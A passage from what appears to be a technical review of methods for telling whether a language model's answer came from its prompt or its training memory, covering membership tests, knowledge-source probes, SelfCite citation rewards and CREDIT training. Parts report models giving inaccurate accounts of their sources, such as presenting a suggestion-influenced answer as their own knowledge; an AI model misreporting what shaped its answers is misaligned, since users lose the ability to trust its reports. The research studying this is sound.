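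These figures may reflect the age of the passages more than whether the models trained on them. The passages labelled as training data dated from before March 2017, and those labelled as unseen dated from after February 2018. All nine models came out in 2024, and their developers probably trained them on much newer versions of Wikipedia. If so, the models had seen many of the "unseen" passages too, and the classifier was separating older text from newer text. Matching the passages by topic lowered the results only slightly, but it doesn't remove differences in date.

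On another dataset, MIMIR, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, no better than chance. Yu and colleagues say this is because MIMIR's training and unseen passages come from different sources. That explanation is hard to accept, because a difference in source would normally make the two groups easier to tell apart.

Using the training labels to choose the direction v_ℓ gave an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 on three models. The evaluation examples included the 100 used to choose the direction, so these results are probably too high.

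Yu and colleagues also state that their method can't establish whether an individual answer came from the prompt or from the training data. A model may take a fact from the prompt even if it was trained on the same document, and a document it wasn't trained on may lead it to recall a fact it learned elsewhere.

### Detecting memory in a single answer

It is more useful for an analyst to know whether a particular answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. A common approach is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mei and colleagues used prompts that contradict the model's memory, so that the answer shows which source it came from. But a probe trained this way may learn to detect the contradiction instead of the source, and so may be unreliable on most retrieved documents,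 which agree with the model's memory.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided contradictions between the passage and the model's memory by making only one of them available as a source at a time. They took the names of people, places and other entities from Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could recall each name without the passage. If it could, they had GPT-4o-mini remove the name from the passage, and the model had to complete a sentence about it from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in for the model to read. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

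Their main probe applies logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to a weighted average of the vectors from all layers. The table shows its results at the first token the model generates.

| Test | Correct label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | Prompt or memory | F1 of 0.91–0.92 |
| SQuAD questions the model couldn't answer without the passage | Prompt | 92–99.6% correct |
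| WebQuestions, with no passage | Memory | 95.5–99.6% correct |
| Known facts with an unrelated passage | Memory | 92% correct |
| Known facts with an unrelated passage that contains the answer's words | Memory | 0.72, where chance is 0.50 |
| Passages that contradict the model's memory | Prompt or memory | F1 of 0.77–0.81 |
| Known facts with the original passage, which answers the question | Unknown | Labelled "prompt" in 87.1% of cases |

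A version that uses the last token of the name instead, and a small neural network rather than logistic regression, reached an F1 of 0.95 to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so some of this performance comes from the wording of the passages.

The fifth test reveals a possible shortcut. In the training examples, the name appears in the passage whenever the right label is "prompt", and never when it is "memory". A probe could therefore learn to detect whether the model is about to write a word that is already in the prompt. Its accuracy fell when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, which is what we would expect if it relied partly on this. With a neural network instead of logistic regression, the result fell to 0.54, almost chance. (Brink and colleagues didn't check that these passages were all truly unrelated, so some of the apparent errors may be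 correct.)

The last row covers the case where deletion scores come out near zero. The probe usually labels these answers as coming from the prompt, although the model would have given them without it. The two results can be compatible, because a model can read an answer from the prompt even when it could have recalled it. But the shortcut would also produce the 87.1%, and no independent record shows where these answers came from. Brink and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probe doesn't simply detect stored facts, but we can't treat 87.1% as a measure of how often models use the prompt rather than memory.

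The probe also has practical limits. It needs the model's weights, must be trained separately for each model, and works best on short factual answers. It gives one label for the whole context and doesn't identify which passage the model used. It could still help find suspicious answers. When the probe indicated that a model had used an irrelevant passage to answer a question whose answer it already knew, the risk of error was up to about 70% higher. When it indicated that the model had relied on memory for something it needed to read in the context, the risk was about 30% higher.

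### Citations trained with ablation rewards

Instead of analysing an answer afterwards, we could train the model to name its sources. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to reward good citations. If r is a statement, C the context and E the set of sentences the model cites for r, the reward adds two terms. One is the fall in log-probability when we delete E, and the other is the change when we keep only E:

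$$\big[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)\big]$$

The probability under the full context cancels, which leaves log p(r | E) − log p(r | C∖E).

The researchers started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already writes citations for individual sentences. For each statement, the model produced up to ten candidate citations, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. They then used 2,000 documents with questions to train the model to prefer those citations to its original ones. Because the selected citations were often longer, the researchers padded the originals with random nearby sentences. Without this padding, the model learned to cite more text, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

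GPT-4o judged the results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries based on long documents.

| Method | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Picking the best candidate | 77.5 |
| Preference training | 77.9 |
| Preference training, then picking the best candidate | 79.1 |
| ContextCite with 256 ablations, on Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 |

Training hardly changed the correctness of the answers (69.6 before and 69.8 after). On HotpotQA, using both terms of the reward to pick candidates gave an F1 of 68.8, compared with 66.6 for only the deletion term and 67.0 for only the other term.

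Chuang and colleagues describe this as teaching a model contributive attribution, which means citing what caused a statement. But GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences *support* the statement. The results therefore show that readers get better evidence, but not whether the model cites what it used. Scoring by support also makes the comparison with ContextCite uneven, since ContextCite tries to find influential sentences whether or not they support the statement.

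Trinh and colleagues warn that in-weight knowledge makes such rewards misleading, as the first table shows. If the model doesn't know the answer and two sentences repeat it, citing one of them gives a reward of log 0.93 − log 0.94, or −0.01. Citing an irrelevant sentence gives log 0.02 − log 0.95, or −3.86. The right citation therefore gets a much higher reward, even though deletion alone would miss it. But if the model knows the answer, the supporting sentence gets 0.01 and the irrelevant one −0.02. The right citation still scores higher, but by less than a hundredth of the previous margin, so small effects of the altered prompt could easily reverse the order.

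So the reward inherits the problem, but it becomes uninformative rather than consistently favouring the wrong sentence. It also gives the model no incentive to admit that it answered from memory, because an empty citation would earn −0.02 here, slightly less than citing the supporting sentence. Favouring the citation is reasonable for a reader who wants evidence, but the citation doesn't show that the answer depended on that sentence. The benchmark results don't separate out statements the model already knew, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

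### Training models to report dependence

Zhou and colleagues chose the opposite behaviour, so that a model names a source only if its answer depended on it. They fine-tuned the four open-weight models whose figures appear earlier using a method called CREDIT. The model answers a question and names any supplied information it relied on. The researchers then apply the test described earlier, which samples four new answers without the supplied information. They edit only the last line of the model's response, leaving its reasoning and answer unchanged. If the information was influential, the line names the source. If the model hadn't given the answer that the information pointed to, or gave it in at least three of the four new samples, the line becomes "RELIED ON: none". They discard cases in which exactly two samples gave that answer and fine-tune the model on the rest.

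The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B on questions with a user's suggestion, where a balanced accuracy of 0.50 is again chance.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 |
| Told to name only what changed its answer | 0.51 |
| Trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning | 0.50 |
| Trained on the same lines, randomly reassigned | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 0.86 |

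The randomly reassigned lines show that learning the format isn't enough. The version trained on its reasoning scored 0.74 on the reasoning itself, but the acknowledgment didn't carry over to the line that users see.

The hardest cases are those where the answer agrees with the suggestion, because the model may have given the same answer without it. A rule that credits every matching suggestion would score 0.50 on these cases. CREDIT raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.64 to 0.74. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to report whether it needed a source that agrees with its answer.

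The trained Qwen3-8B still makes this mistake often. Across six types of information, it was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases. In 48 of 50 false attributions that the researchers examined, the model credited information it hadn't needed. In 32 of 50 omissions, it presented an answer that the information had influenced as its own knowledge. Both kinds of error were more common when the model was unsure of the answer.

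Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The skill transferred only partly to other material:

- Balanced accuracy rose by 0.24 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and by 0.11 for users who claimed to be experts, but by only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt. Rewording the templates reduced the gains for metadata and claimed expertise to 0.04 and 0.08.
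- On longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, it rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 in three training runs.
- When two sources gave conflicting answers, it rose from 0.64 to 0.75. But if the influential source was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models named it in only 8–9% of cases.

Training the model on user suggestions alone made it worse on other types. Its balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

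CREDIT is meant to give no credit to a source that agrees with the model's memory. A user who sees a correct "none" learns that the source didn't change the answer, so its agreement with the model is independent support. But Zhou and colleagues point out that their test detects only changes in the answer, so the model may still have used the source internally.

If two retrieved passages give the same answer and the model doesn't already know it, withholding either one still leaves the other, so neither would count as influential. The training target would then be "none", which would falsely indicate to the user that the model answered from its own knowledge. The experiments with several sources used conflicting answers, so they don't test this case. Adding a no-context run to the labelling would catch the error, because the model would no longer give the same answer.
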